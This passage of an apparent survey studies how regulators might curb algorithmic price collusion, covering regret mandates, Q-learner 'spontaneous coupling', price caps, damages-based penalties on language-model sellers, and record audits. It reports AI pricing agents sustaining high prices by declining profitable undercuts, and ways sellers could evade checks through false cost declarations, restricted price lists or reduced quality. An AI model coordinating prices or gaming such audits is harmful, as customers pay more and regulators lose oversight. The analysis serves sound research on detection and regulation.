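The learner shares in the gains. A rival that earns $c$ a round must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds. Against such a rival, a fixed price of $c/2$ would earn at least $c^2/8$ a round, so a no-regret learner earns at least that much.

If the learner has no swap regret, neither owner can gain more than a negligible amount by changing programs. The learner is already making the best reply to a rival that never changes its behaviour. The rival's owner has little to gain because, as Deng and co-authors proved, no strategy against a no-swap-regret learner earns more in the long run than the best fixed distribution of prices.

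A learner with only the external guarantee is easier to exploit. In the three-action example from the previous section, the payoffs change after 500 of 1,000 rounds. Suppose a program always plays the action with the highest running total. It stays with action 1 until round 750, when that action's total has fallen to zero. Action 2's total is still negative from the first half, so the program switches to action 3, which earns nothing. The program finishes with zero, as much as the best fixed action would have earned, so it has no external regret. But action 2 would have earned 1 in each of the last 250 rounds. Hartline uses a similar game to show how a rival that controls the change can profit from these outdated totals. Swap regret detects the mistake because it compares action 3 with the alternatives only over the rounds in which the program played it.

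It is hard to say who, if anyone, did wrong in the market with the unreacting rival. The two sellers exchanged no messages and neither punished the other, so they did not collude by Harrington's definition. But the rival broke the rule under a mandate that covers both sellers. The learner charged just under 1, and the rival could have earned almost 1 a round instead of 0.37 by always charging slightly less than that, so it fails even the weaker test by about 0.6 a round. The rival's owner could fairly object that the learner would have cut its price in response, but regret doesn't account for such reactions.

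If the mandate covers only programs that learn, nobody broke it, because the rival is just a list of prices and a random number generator. Sellers could also comply with a mandate limited to external regret and still charge high prices, since Maiti and colleagues prove that a no-external-regret learner and a no-swap-regret learner can sustain them together.

Hartline would hold the rival responsible. A seller that posts high prices to get others to raise theirs looks the same as an ignorant one that posts them by mistake, and Hartline counts neither as competitive. This rule is clear, but it would require a regulator to penalise a shop for setting prices without regard to its competitor, which most people would consider the opposite of collusion.

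The size of the effect depends on the market. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that the buyer always buys from someone, even in their version with differentiated products. In the duopoly from the earlier sections, buyers can choose not to buy. A no-regret learner's rival then does best by fixing its price at about 1.63, and the learner responds by charging about 1.54. The rival earns 23.7 and the learner 29.1, compared with 22.3 each under competition, and the average price is a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The rival's regret is only about 1.5 a round, so a mandate that allowed this much regret would not prevent the higher prices.

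### Learners that drift upwards together

High prices can also arise when neither seller is trying to profit from the other's program. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not learn to punish a price cut. One of their markets has two permitted prices, 0.50 and 2, and no costs. Together the sellers sell 3 units minus the lower price, and each earns:

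| | Rival charges 0.50 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Seller charges 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, yet the learners can spend much of their time at the high one. Suppose both charge 2 and estimate that price's value at about 1. Each occasionally tries 0.50, earns 1.25, and raises its estimate of the low price's value. Eventually one learner switches to the low price. The other's sales drop to nothing, so it soon switches too. Both now earn 0.625, and their estimates of the low price's value fall.

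But their estimates for the high price hardly change, because each seller revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged, and neither now charges 2 except in a rare experiment. Those estimates still mostly reflect the time when both were charging 2. Once the low price looks worse than the high one, both sellers return to 2 within a short time of each other, before either has learned how badly a price of 2 does against a rival at 0.50. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their errors are linked because each one's profit depends on both prices.

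More experimenting breaks the link, though it can take a great deal. Banchio and Mantegazza worked this out for a game in which two players each decide whether to put \$2 into a pool that grows by a factor $g$, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. Each player always does better by keeping the \$2, but both are better off if both invest. When the two start with the same estimates, continued cooperation is possible if the share of moves that a learner makes at random is below

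$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

For $g = 1.8$ the threshold is two-thirds. Programmers usually set the share at a tenth or less.

A less demanding remedy is for each seller to also revise its estimates for prices it did not charge. After a round in which both sellers charged 0.50, each can work out that a price of 2 would have earned nothing and lower its estimate for that price. Both soon estimate that the high price is worth almost nothing, and they stay at 0.50. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found this effect in simulations of a market with 100 permitted prices and a unit cost of 2. Learners that revised only the estimate for the price they had charged ended up with prices above the competitive level, while learners that revised the estimates for every price competed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, in the same market, learners that revise all their estimates at the same speed and continue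 to experiment a little can settle only at 2.03 or 2.13, the two permitted prices that are competitive.

The same remedy works for bidders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), two bidders who have moved from a bid of 0.3 to 0.4 will drift back to 0.3 if their estimate of what it earns dates only from when both were bidding it. If they also calculate what 0.3 would have earned against a rival bidding 0.4, the result is always zero, and they stop returning to 0.3. The remedy works by making bidders short-sighted, since the calculation ignores the chance that the rival would also return to 0.3.

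Spontaneous coupling should need learners that keep meeting, and Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. In a pre-registered experiment, agents in the differentiated duopoly either kept the same partner or drew a new one at random after each episode. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price. Keeping the same partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27, and the difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. The rise was no smaller when agents could not see their rivals' prices, and so could not punish a price cut, and in that condition it lasted to the end of training.

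This is good evidence that learners can reach higher prices without punishment, but weaker evidence that coupling is the reason. Arslan and colleagues settled on that explanation after seeing most of their data. They then committed to further predictions before testing them, and the results went in the predicted direction for only about half.

A rule that required programs to learn what they would have earned at prices they did not charge would be simpler than a mandate on regret, but also narrower. The results of Banchio and Mantegazza concern learners without memory, so they don't show that the rule would work for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, which remembered the last round and learned to punish price cuts. The seller also needs to know how much it would have sold at other prices, which is harder to work out if it is not allowed to see its rival's prices.

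### What a mandate would cost

Software with vanishing swap regret is easy to write. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that gives each permitted price its own learner with low external regret. The learner for 1.80, for example, learns what the program should have charged in the rounds when it charged 1.80. In each round the program sets its probabilities so that it uses each price's learner as often as it charges that price. The program then has low swap regret because each learner has low external regret.

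A larger drawback is the time this method takes. With $k$ permitted prices and $n$ rounds, its best version keeps swap regret per round below $2h\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$, where $h$ is the most a seller can earn in a round. With 15 prices, the program needs about 65,000 rounds to guarantee a regret of no more than 5 percent of $h$. That would take 45 days for a shop that changes its price every minute and 178 years for one that changes it daily. Guaranteeing the same limit on external regret alone would take about 4,300 rounds. These figures assume that the seller can tell what every price would have earned. If it sees only the profit from the price it charged, even the external guarantee takes about 112,000 rounds.

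The formula covers the worst case, and learners in real markets may need fewer rounds. In the simulations of Bichler and colleagues, two learners that could work out the profit from every price reached the competitive region within 10,000 rounds. Learners without that ability typically needed 600,000, and sometimes several million.

A compliant program must also randomise its prices. If its next price is predictable, some sequence of rival prices will make that price a poor choice every time, so no predictable program can guarantee low regret. A program whose only feedback is its own profit must also keep trying prices with low estimated profits. Shops that want steady prices would have to accept some random variation.

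Some sensible pricing would break the rule. Regret counts only the current round's profit, so a new café that sells cheap coffee for a month to win regular customers would show regret on each sale. A hotel that holds back rooms for late bookings would show regret too. A mandate could exempt such cases, but the regulator would then have to judge whether a seller was investing in customers or declining to undercut a rival.

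Owners would also have a commercial reason to avoid compliance. Bichler and colleagues had a language-model agent compete for 2,000 rounds against learners given only their own profits as feedback, including a version of the Blum–Mansour method. The language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The result depends on the information available to the learner. In another match, a learner that could calculate the profit from every price earned 71 percent of the combined profit against a language-model agent with a different set-up.

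### Whether language models can comply

A language-model agent has no formula for updating prices that an engineer could prove anything about, so Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret in experiments. The models they tested, including GPT-4, often kept external regret low in repeated games and when payoffs changed over time. But GPT-4 failed in some simple cases, and low regret in many tests does not guarantee low regret against every rival.

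The pricing agents that kept prices high would fail such a mandate. In the records that Bichler and colleagues examined, these agents sometimes chose not to undercut a rival, even when it was profitable, because they expected undercutting to lower the rival's future prices. Each such choice adds to their regret. The agents that worked from summaries priced competitively against one another, but a simple algorithm that Bichler and colleagues fitted to their behaviour is not a no-regret learner, since some sequences of rival prices make its regret grow without limit. A mandate would therefore probably exclude these agents too, even though they did not keep prices high.

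Training might help. Park and colleagues proposed penalising a model for its regret during training, and proved that in a very small model this can produce a known no-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this to swap regret, and the trained model reproduces the Blum–Mansour method. Both proofs cover only single-layer models, which are far simpler than anything a shop would use as an agent.

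*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) presents conditions under which reasoning models eventually play a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Two sellers that hold their price at 1.925 under threat of permanent punishment are playing such an equilibrium, so this guarantee would not stop an agent from charging the monopoly price.

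An owner could get around the problem by using the language model only for tasks such as reading the news and forecasting demand, and having a no-swap-regret program pick the price from a list. The regulator would then have to check who writes the list, because regret compares a seller's prices only with other prices on it. If the language model wrote a list with no price below 1.80, the program could comply fully without ever charging less.

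## Capping or penalising prices and profits

A seller that can only choose prices of 1.80 or more cannot obey a rule against charging more than 1.60, though it can obey a rule about how it learns. The argument for regulating the price itself is that high prices harm customers however the sellers arrived at them.

*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) gives an extreme example of high prices without collusion. Two sellers estimate demand by least squares, and each sets the price it expects to earn the most in the current round. Neither rewards or punishes the other. Prices tend towards the competitive level in the long run, but both sellers repeatedly raise their prices to collusive levels and then cut them again. A rule on prices would affect these episodes, while a ban on messages or retaliation would not.

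### Where the rule enters the agent's objective

An unregulated seller $i$ tries to maximise its discounted profit, the sum of $\delta^t \pi_{i,t}$ over all rounds $t$. A regulator can change this problem in three ways:

| Rule | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | $\pi_{i,t}$, choosing only among prices with $p_{i,t} \le \bar p$ |
| Penalty in the reward | $\pi_{i,t} - \lambda \max(0,\, p_{i,t} - p^N)$ |
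| Fine afterwards | $\pi_{i,t} - \phi_t\,(F + X_{i,t})$, on average |

$\bar p$ is the cap, $p^N$ is the competitive price, and λ is the weight on the penalty. In the last row, $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection, $F$ is a fixed fine, and $X_{i,t}$ is damages that grow with the overcharge.

A programmer can impose a price cap by deleting the higher prices from the agent's list, so the agent does not have to learn it. A penalty in the reward changes the training signal, but no money changes hands. A fine does take money from the owner, but it affects a learning agent only if it appears in the profit record the agent learns from. If the owner pays the fine from another account, the agent will keep pricing as before.

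A cap at the competitive price of 1.473 would end high prices in the duopoly. A regulator unsure of that price would have to leave some margin, and the sellers could then coordinate on the cap. Such a cap would still reduce the harm, but it would make the remaining coordination easier to sustain. If the cap is 1.60, two sellers who both charge it earn 27.2 each, and the best undercut earns only 27.8. By the earlier calculation for permanent punishment, the sellers can sustain the capped price with a discount factor as low as about 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the monopoly price.

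Capping profit is riskier, because profit falls again above the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charge 2.35 earn 22.3 each, the same as at the competitive price, so they could meet a profit cap of 22.3 while charging far more than a monopolist would.

A designer can also penalise the conduct behind the price. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, subtract a penalty from a Q-learner's profit when it treats a rival differently after a deviation:

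$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\big|\Pr(p \mid \text{rival deviated}) - \Pr(p \mid \text{rival did not})\big|$$

Half the sum is the total variation distance between the agent's two sets of price probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A seller incurs no penalty if it charges 1.473 whatever its rival does. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two players and a large enough λ, Q-learning cannot settle on collusion sustained by threats of punishment. In their simulations, collusion fell substantially whether sellers set prices or quantities.

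The designer must be able to recognise a deviation, but doesn't necessarily need to know the competitive price. However, the distance depends on whether the agent's response differs, not on how much. A seller that always goes from 1.78 to 1.77 after a rival's cut is penalised as much as one that goes to 1.54. An ordinary competitor that follows its rival's price down is penalised too. The proof doesn't cover high prices that need no threats, like those of the sellers estimating demand.

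### Why a fixed fine may leave the price alone

*Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) argues that the size of a fine matters less than how it varies with the price. In its model, a cartel chooses its prices over time, knowing that customers may become suspicious. If investigators catch the cartel, each member pays a fixed fine plus accumulated damages, and the firms compete from then on.

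Harrington assumes that the chance of detection depends on how much the price has just changed. He does so because, if detection depended only on the price level, a cartel would raise its price sharply at the start and lower it afterwards. Real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine instead raised their prices over many periods.

The cartel in the model also raises its price gradually until the price settles. At that point, a small price change hardly affects the chance of detection, and a fixed fine doesn't depend on the price. The expected fine therefore doesn't affect which price is best for the cartel, and it ends up charging the monopoly price. A large enough fine can still deter firms from forming a cartel, or slow the price rise.

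Damages are different because they increase with every cent of overcharge. The long-run price $P^*$ satisfies

$$\pi'(P^*) = \kappa\, x'(P^*), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta\,\phi_0\,\gamma}{1-\delta\beta(1-\phi_0)}.$$

The left side is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and the right side is the extra damages the cartel can expect to pay. The overcharge $x$ is the amount by which the price exceeds the competitive price, times the units sold. The damages multiple γ is three under American law, though settlements often come to less. $\phi_0$ is the chance of detection at a steady price, and β is the fraction of past damages that plaintiffs can still prove a period later. Together these give κ, the expected damages per dollar of overcharge.

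Applied to the standard duopoly, the condition gives these prices:

| Expected damages per dollar of overcharge | Cartel's long-run price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed fine only) | 1.925 | 1 |
| \$0.50 | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| \$0.75 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| \$0.89 | 1.47 | 0 |

Measuring the overcharge from a lower benchmark can raise the cartel's price. If a court measures it from the unit cost of 1 instead of from 1.473, damages become a fixed share of profit. Taking half of the profit at every price doesn't change which price is most profitable, so the cartel goes back to 1.925. With damages of \$0.50 per dollar of overcharge, lowering the benchmark only to 1.40 raises the price slightly, from 1.82 to 1.83, because a cartel that charges more sells fewer units on which it owes damages.

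The result on fixed fines assumes that customers notice price changes but not price levels. A program that compares every price with a benchmark would detect levels, and Harrington acknowledges that a fixed fine would then have some effect. The percentage fines of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for instance, reduced market division because their program checked what the firms were producing. The result on damages should hold whether detection depends on price changes or price levels.

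There is also some evidence from the bread industry, where *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* finds that stricter enforcement reduced markups when firms faced a credible threat of large damage awards. But *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) shows that penalties can also make a cartel more stable and so allow higher prices. All of this concerns cartels that meet and leave documents behind. Sellers that coordinate tacitly would owe damages only if the law punished the price itself.

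### A hidden penalty on language-model sellers

Garra built such a penalty into the duopoly for DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. Each round, a program works out the price index $z_t$ from the average of the two prices, and its average $\bar z_t$ over the last 25 rounds. From the 25th round on, the detection probability is

$$\phi_t = \min\{1,\; 0.02 + 0.8\max(0,\,\bar z_t - 0.2) + 0.5\max(0,\,z_t - z_{t-1})\}.$$

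Each seller also builds up damages from its own overcharge on the $q_{i,t}$ units it sells:

$$X_{i,t} = 0.9\,X_{i,t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0,\; p_{i,t}-1.473)\,q_{i,t}.$$

Each round, the program subtracts the expected penalty, $\phi_t X_{i,t}$, from the profit it reports to the agent, instead of imposing occasional random fines. The agents have no information about the formula or the existence of a regulator.

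If both sellers hold their price at 1.925, the detection probability is 0.66 and each seller's damages build up to 24.7. The penalty is then 16.3 a round, which leaves each seller 17.4 of its 33.75 profit, less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. At a price of 1.65, the penalty is only about 2 and each seller keeps 26.9. Two sellers that coordinated perfectly would therefore still choose a price well above the competitive one.

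Two other conditions did not target profits. In one, the prompt included the line "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and warned of possible penalties for sustained high prices. In the other, a third seller entered and charged a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each round. Because the entrant takes customers from the two language-model sellers, Garra recalculated their benchmarks as 1.389 for the competitive price and 1.563 for the monopoly price.

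Each condition had seven runs with each of the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. P1 warned against undermining profitability, and P2 mentioned that undercutting sells more. The results for the last 50 of 300 rounds were:

| Condition | P1 price | P1 index | P1 runs above competitive price | P2 price | P2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
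| Written warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

Under P1, the penalty brought the average price close to the competitive level, although a price of 1.65 would have earned the sellers more. The agents do not seem to have worked out that they were being penalised. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found only ordinary business talk, such as the "severe penalty for being undercut". Many P1 plans still mentioned stable coordination, but now around \$1.47. If only the outcome matters, P1 succeeded, because customers paid nearly the competitive price even if the agents were still trying to coordinate.

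The random seller lowered prices most, partly through ordinary competition, which alone lowers the competitive benchmark from 1.473 to 1.389. The agents' prices fell below even the lower benchmark, and Garra doubts that such prices are a good target. This remedy also requires someone to run a real business that sets prices at random. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) discusses a more practical version, in which a regulator that sees high prices but has no proof of conspiracy encourages new firms to enter. New firms are harder to coordinate with and leave less profit for the others to share, but subsidising their entry can be expensive.

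The ranking of the remedies is uncertain because the study used a single model and seven runs per cell. Its significance tests compare the two prompts within each condition, but don't compare the remedies with each other. Based on the counts alone, a gap as large as seven runs against three would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and the gap between the warning and the penalty could easily be due to chance. Garra calls the results exploratory and the penalty's settings a calibration, so other settings might work better or worse.

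### A warden with a light touch

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a much weaker effect from fines chosen by a language model. The sellers were the small DeepSeek-R1 agents described earlier, and another copy of the same model acted as a "warden" that saw both firms' prices and profits and could fine each of them every round. Over 20 runs, the average profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.39 and the average price from 1.669 to 1.641, both well within the noise. In a market with three sellers, the profit gain rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with the warden.

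The warden's instructions help explain this. Its top priority was low prices, but it also had to fine the firms as little as possible, with "minimal impact on the profitability of the firms". Its fines came to about 4 percent of profit in the two-seller market.

Garra's penalty took a similar share, 4.7 percent of profit over the last 50 rounds under P1, but only because prices had already fallen. At the monopoly price it would have taken nearly half. A small total of fines can therefore mean that the threat worked or that there was hardly any threat. The sellers' ability matters too, because this small model also responded poorly to direct orders about prices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fines in general, but it suggests that telling a model to act as regulator is no substitute for a schedule of fines that rises steeply with the price.

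### A false cost of 1.53

Garra's program could use the competitive price because the experimenter had written the demand formula and set the unit cost. In a real market, a regulator would probably have to ask the sellers about their costs, and sellers have a reason to lie.

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and the regulator knows demand but not cost. It can check whether the price is competitive in three steps:

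1. At 1.925 each seller serves 36.5 of the 100 buyers, so 63.5 percent do not buy from it.
2. The competitive margin equals 0.25 divided by that fraction, which is 0.25 / 0.635 = 0.394.
3. The price is competitive if the unit cost is 1.925 − 0.394 = 1.531.

A seller whose true cost is 1 can therefore declare a cost of about 1.53, and its monopoly price will look exactly competitive. The regulator would compute a price index of 0, and a penalty on overcharges would also be zero. The seller could justify a price of 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, by declaring a cost of only 1.26.

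The regulator can also overestimate the cost by honest mistake. A 10 percent overestimate raises its estimate of the competitive price from 1.473 to about 1.56, a fifth of the way to the monopoly price.

Sellers could also misrepresent demand. If the regulator believed that buyers saw the products as more different than they do, using 0.60 instead of 0.25 in the demand formula, a price of 1.925 would look competitive at the true cost of 1. Sales figures would barely reveal the error, since the regulator would expect each seller to sell 34.7 units at that price and each actually sells 36.5. The regulator would need to see how sales respond to price changes, and sellers that hold their prices steady provide little such evidence.

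One reply is that officials already estimate costs. Regulators of electricity and water networks set prices from audited accounts, and in American price-fixing cases, as Harrington notes, courts choose a "competitive price" to calculate damages. Hiding a false cost also takes work, because the seller needs invoices or accounts to explain the missing profit. A seller that declares a cost of 1.53 reports a profit of 14.4 a round while earning 33.75, which leaves 19.4 to explain.

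This reply is convincing for a water company, which has one network, slowly changing costs and a regulator that inspects its books every year, but less so for an online shop with thousands of products. A seller could also buy its stock from a sister company at 1.53, with genuine invoices. Damages cases are easier than a standing rule because a court estimates the competitive price only once, for a past period, after finding that the firms broke the law. A penalty in an agent's reward requires that estimate before every price the agent sets.

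### Penalising one seller for a price that several made

Even with perfect information about costs, a penalty based on the market outcome can fall on the wrong seller. In Garra's formula, the detection probability depends on the average price of both sellers, while the damages depend on each seller's own price.

Suppose one seller always charges 1.925 and the other charges 1.66, its most profitable one-round reply. The second seller is doing what a competitor should. But the average price is high, so the detection probability is 0.43, and 1.66 still counts as an overcharge. The undercutter pays a penalty of about 7.5 a round, and the other seller pays about 6.2. The undercutter pays more because it sells nearly three times as many units, although the penalty takes a smaller share of its profit.

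The regulator could instead compare each seller's price with its best reply to the rival. The undercutter would then comply, but the price rule would become a rule on regret, with the drawbacks already described. A cap on each seller's own price avoids the problem, because a seller's compliance doesn't depend on what others charge.

A seller may also have a good reason to charge more than the current round seems to justify. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a firm with a backlog, where each new order makes later production more expensive. They also cite estimates that markups have risen from roughly 20 to 60 percent since the 1980s. Economists attribute the rise partly to weaker enforcement, but also to higher overheads and changes in technology. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* warns that without a way to attribute high prices to coordination,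 enforcers will either fail to act or penalise lawful conduct. Someone who cares only about the harm could accept some penalties on blameless sellers, much as a pollution tax also applies to careful factories, though this is easier to defend for a small charge than for treble damages.

### What sellers can change besides the price

Sellers that are not allowed to raise their prices can still divide up territories, as in the case of the telephone companies, and a price test misses this. They can also let quality decline together.

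In the duopoly formula, buyers care only about quality minus price, so lower quality can fully replace a higher price. Suppose that each cent of quality a seller removes also saves it a cent of cost. Both sellers keep their price at 1.473 but reduce quality from 2 to 1.548, which lowers their unit cost from 1 to 0.548. Each now has a margin of 0.925, sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75. Profits and the harm to buyers are the same as at the monopoly price, but the price index is still 0. To detect the change, the regulator would have to measure quality, or notice that costs had fallen by nearly half while prices stayed the same.

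## Auditing and certifying agents instead of constraining them

Some researchers would let a seller use any pricing agent, with any data and instructions, as long as it passed a test, just as a car maker may build any engine that meets the emissions limits. The test could examine the seller's sales records, the bids of a whole industry, the agent's written reasoning, or its behaviour in a simulated market.

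### An audit of the seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to test the prices that a seller has actually charged. They start from swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. The auditor doesn't know the seller's unit cost, only that it lies between $\underline c$ and $\bar c$. The seller's plausible regret after $T$ rounds is the lowest regret that any cost in this range would give:

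$$R_* = \min_{c\in[\underline c,\,\bar c]}\;\max_{f}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(f(p^t)-c)\,x^t(f(p^t))-(p^t-c)\,x^t(p^t)\Big]$$

Here $p^t$ is the price in round $t$, $f$ maps each price to a substitute price, and $x^t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold in that round at price $p$. The seller is plausibly non-collusive if, for some cost in the range, its regret approaches zero as play continues.

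A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. The standard also allows prices to move together for ordinary reasons, such as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they all know demand is higher then.

External regret would be too weak a test. Hartline and colleagues show this with an example in which one seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. The competitive prices are about 0.50 for the seller and 0.55 for its rival, but the rival always charges 0.66. The seller charges the low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret includes that gain.

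For each round, the seller records the probability its program gave to each permitted price, the price it then drew, and how much it sold. The auditor does not need the rivals' prices or the demand formula.

The difficulty is that nobody sees what the seller would have sold at other prices. The auditor estimates it by giving more weight to prices that the seller rarely charges:

$$\hat x^t(p) = \begin{cases} x^t(p)\,/\,\pi^t(p) & \text{if the seller charged } p \text{ in round } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

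where $\pi^t(p)$ is the recorded probability of charging $p$. Suppose that a seller in the standard duopoly charges 1.925 with probability 0.9 and 1.66 with probability 0.1, while its rival always charges 1.925. Whenever it charges 1.66, it sells 62.4 units. The auditor enters 62.4 / 0.1 = 624 for those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages out at 62.4 over many rounds. The same method gives 36.5 units at 1.925. If the unit cost is 1, replacing 1.925 with 1.66 would have raised profit from 33.75 to 41.17 in nine-tenths of rounds, so the seller's regret is about 6.7 a round.

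The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in the range, takes the lowest result and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target level of regret.

### Why prices must vary at random

A seller that charges 1.925 in every round leaves no evidence of what 1.66 would have earned. Occasional price cuts are not enough if the seller chooses their timing, because it could cut prices on quiet days, when the cuts would look unprofitable. Drawing prices at random and recording the probabilities prevents this, and Hartline and colleagues note that cryptography can prove that the seller drew its prices that way.

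They also describe how to make an existing program auditable. In a small, randomly chosen fraction of rounds, the seller ignores the program and picks one of the permitted prices, each with equal probability. If there are 15 prices and each has a 1 percent chance of being picked this way in any round, the seller ignores the program in 15 percent of rounds. The program must still work despite missing those rounds, and the seller loses some profit in them.

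The number of rounds that is enough for a reliable audit is

$$T = 2\,\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\,p_{\max}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of permitted prices, $p_{\max}$ the highest of them, $r$ the target regret, $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability of any price, and α the accepted chance of error. For 15 prices with at least 1 percent each, a target of 5 percent of the highest price, and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 17 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need 530 years. Experimenting less would save profit but require even more rounds.

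The formula covers the worst case, so an audit could work with less data in an ordinary market. But nobody has yet proved a much better guarantee for this kind of audit, and its designers recommend it mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

### Sellers that avoid some prices

The 2024 audit works only if there is some chance in every round that the seller could charge any permitted price. A shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail, even if it competed hard. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by testing pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the records.

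They rely on the assumption that raising a price never increases sales. If the seller never charges a given price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it does charge. If the seller charges no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. Avoiding 3.00 now makes little difference to the shop's audit, because the auditor assumes that the shop could have earned at most a cent more per unit there than at 2.99.

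Only sellers that skip some prices but try others nearby become auditable. A seller that always charges the competitive price of 1.473 would still fail, because the auditor would have to assume that it could have sold the same 47.1 units at 1.925 and earned 21.3 more a round, whatever its cost. Hartline and colleagues accept such false alarms because they think sellers should have to show that they compete. They also prove that no audit could be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with lasting regret.

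The refinement also helps sellers that have no record of their price probabilities. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can instead use how often the program charged each price over a stretch of rounds.

Both versions assess only what the seller did, not what its program might have done. If a program tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to collude or compete, and the toss led it to compete, the seller would pass. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of the records alone can reliably measure the regret of the program itself.

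### High prices that fit a higher cost

Giving sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs lets some of them pass an audit while charging high prices. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learners without memory of past prices, with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, the learners settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable correlated equilibrium.

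The auditor estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 a round using its true cost of 0.1, but at only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 possible. The program had used the true cost throughout, so nobody had lied, but the prices it found would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

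Hartline and colleagues reply that the regulator should investigate the market and set a bound on reasonable costs. American courts call such an inquiry into the circumstances the "rule of reason", as opposed to a "per se" rule, which forbids a practice outright. Regulators could also require software vendors to log the cost that each seller enters. Such a log would have exposed the Q-learner, though not a seller that entered a false cost.

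An upper bound on costs is easier to find than the exact cost, but it allows some high prices. If the regulator of the standard duopoly accepted costs of up to 1.20, both sellers could charge 1.65 and pass. That is 39 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The simulation also shows that the formal audit is far from practical. It compared estimated regret with the threshold but left out the formal audit's margin of error. The sellers chose among 19 prices and experimented in 1 percent of rounds, so at 95 percent confidence the margin after a million rounds would have been about 150. No seller in that market can earn even 1 a round, so every seller would have failed with the margin included.

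A seller that is bad at pricing also fails the audit. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because good pricing software is easy to get and a business has no sensible reason to use a bad program. That is a fair answer for a large online shop, but it is less convincing for the café that sells cheap coffee to win regular customers, which shows regret because it plans ahead.

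### Safe tests and the collusion they miss

Other economists have designed tests that put the burden of proof on the accuser. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that parallel conduct alone is not enough to bring a collusion case. Plaintiffs must show that an agreement is plausible before they can demand a firm's private documents. Chassang and Ortner explain that the court wanted to protect firms from expensive, baseless lawsuits, and argue that statistical evidence from "safe tests" could meet this concern.

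A competitive firm passes a safe test with a probability that approaches 1, whatever its costs and the demand it faces. A firm fails only if no plausible competitive explanation fits its behaviour. Chassang and co-authors developed such tests for procurement auctions, in which firms bid for a contract. One test estimates how a firm's chances of winning would have changed if it had bid differently, then checks whether a competitive firm could have made the same bids.

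Safe tests and the audits of Hartline and co-authors give opposite results when the data contain little information. A safe test would have to pass the seller that always charges 1.473, because its behaviour could be competitive and in fact is, while the pessimistic audit fails the same seller for not having proved that its behaviour is competitive. The safe test seems better suited to deciding whom to investigate, where a false alarm could mean years in court. The audit would be a condition for using pricing software, and a seller that failed could start trying more prices.

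Cartels can change their behaviour once they know the test, and the threat of penalties can make cartels more stable. Chassang and Ortner report that Ortner and co-authors proved that safe tests avoid this problem. Screening with them creates no new ways for firms to collude and doesn't harm competitive industries.

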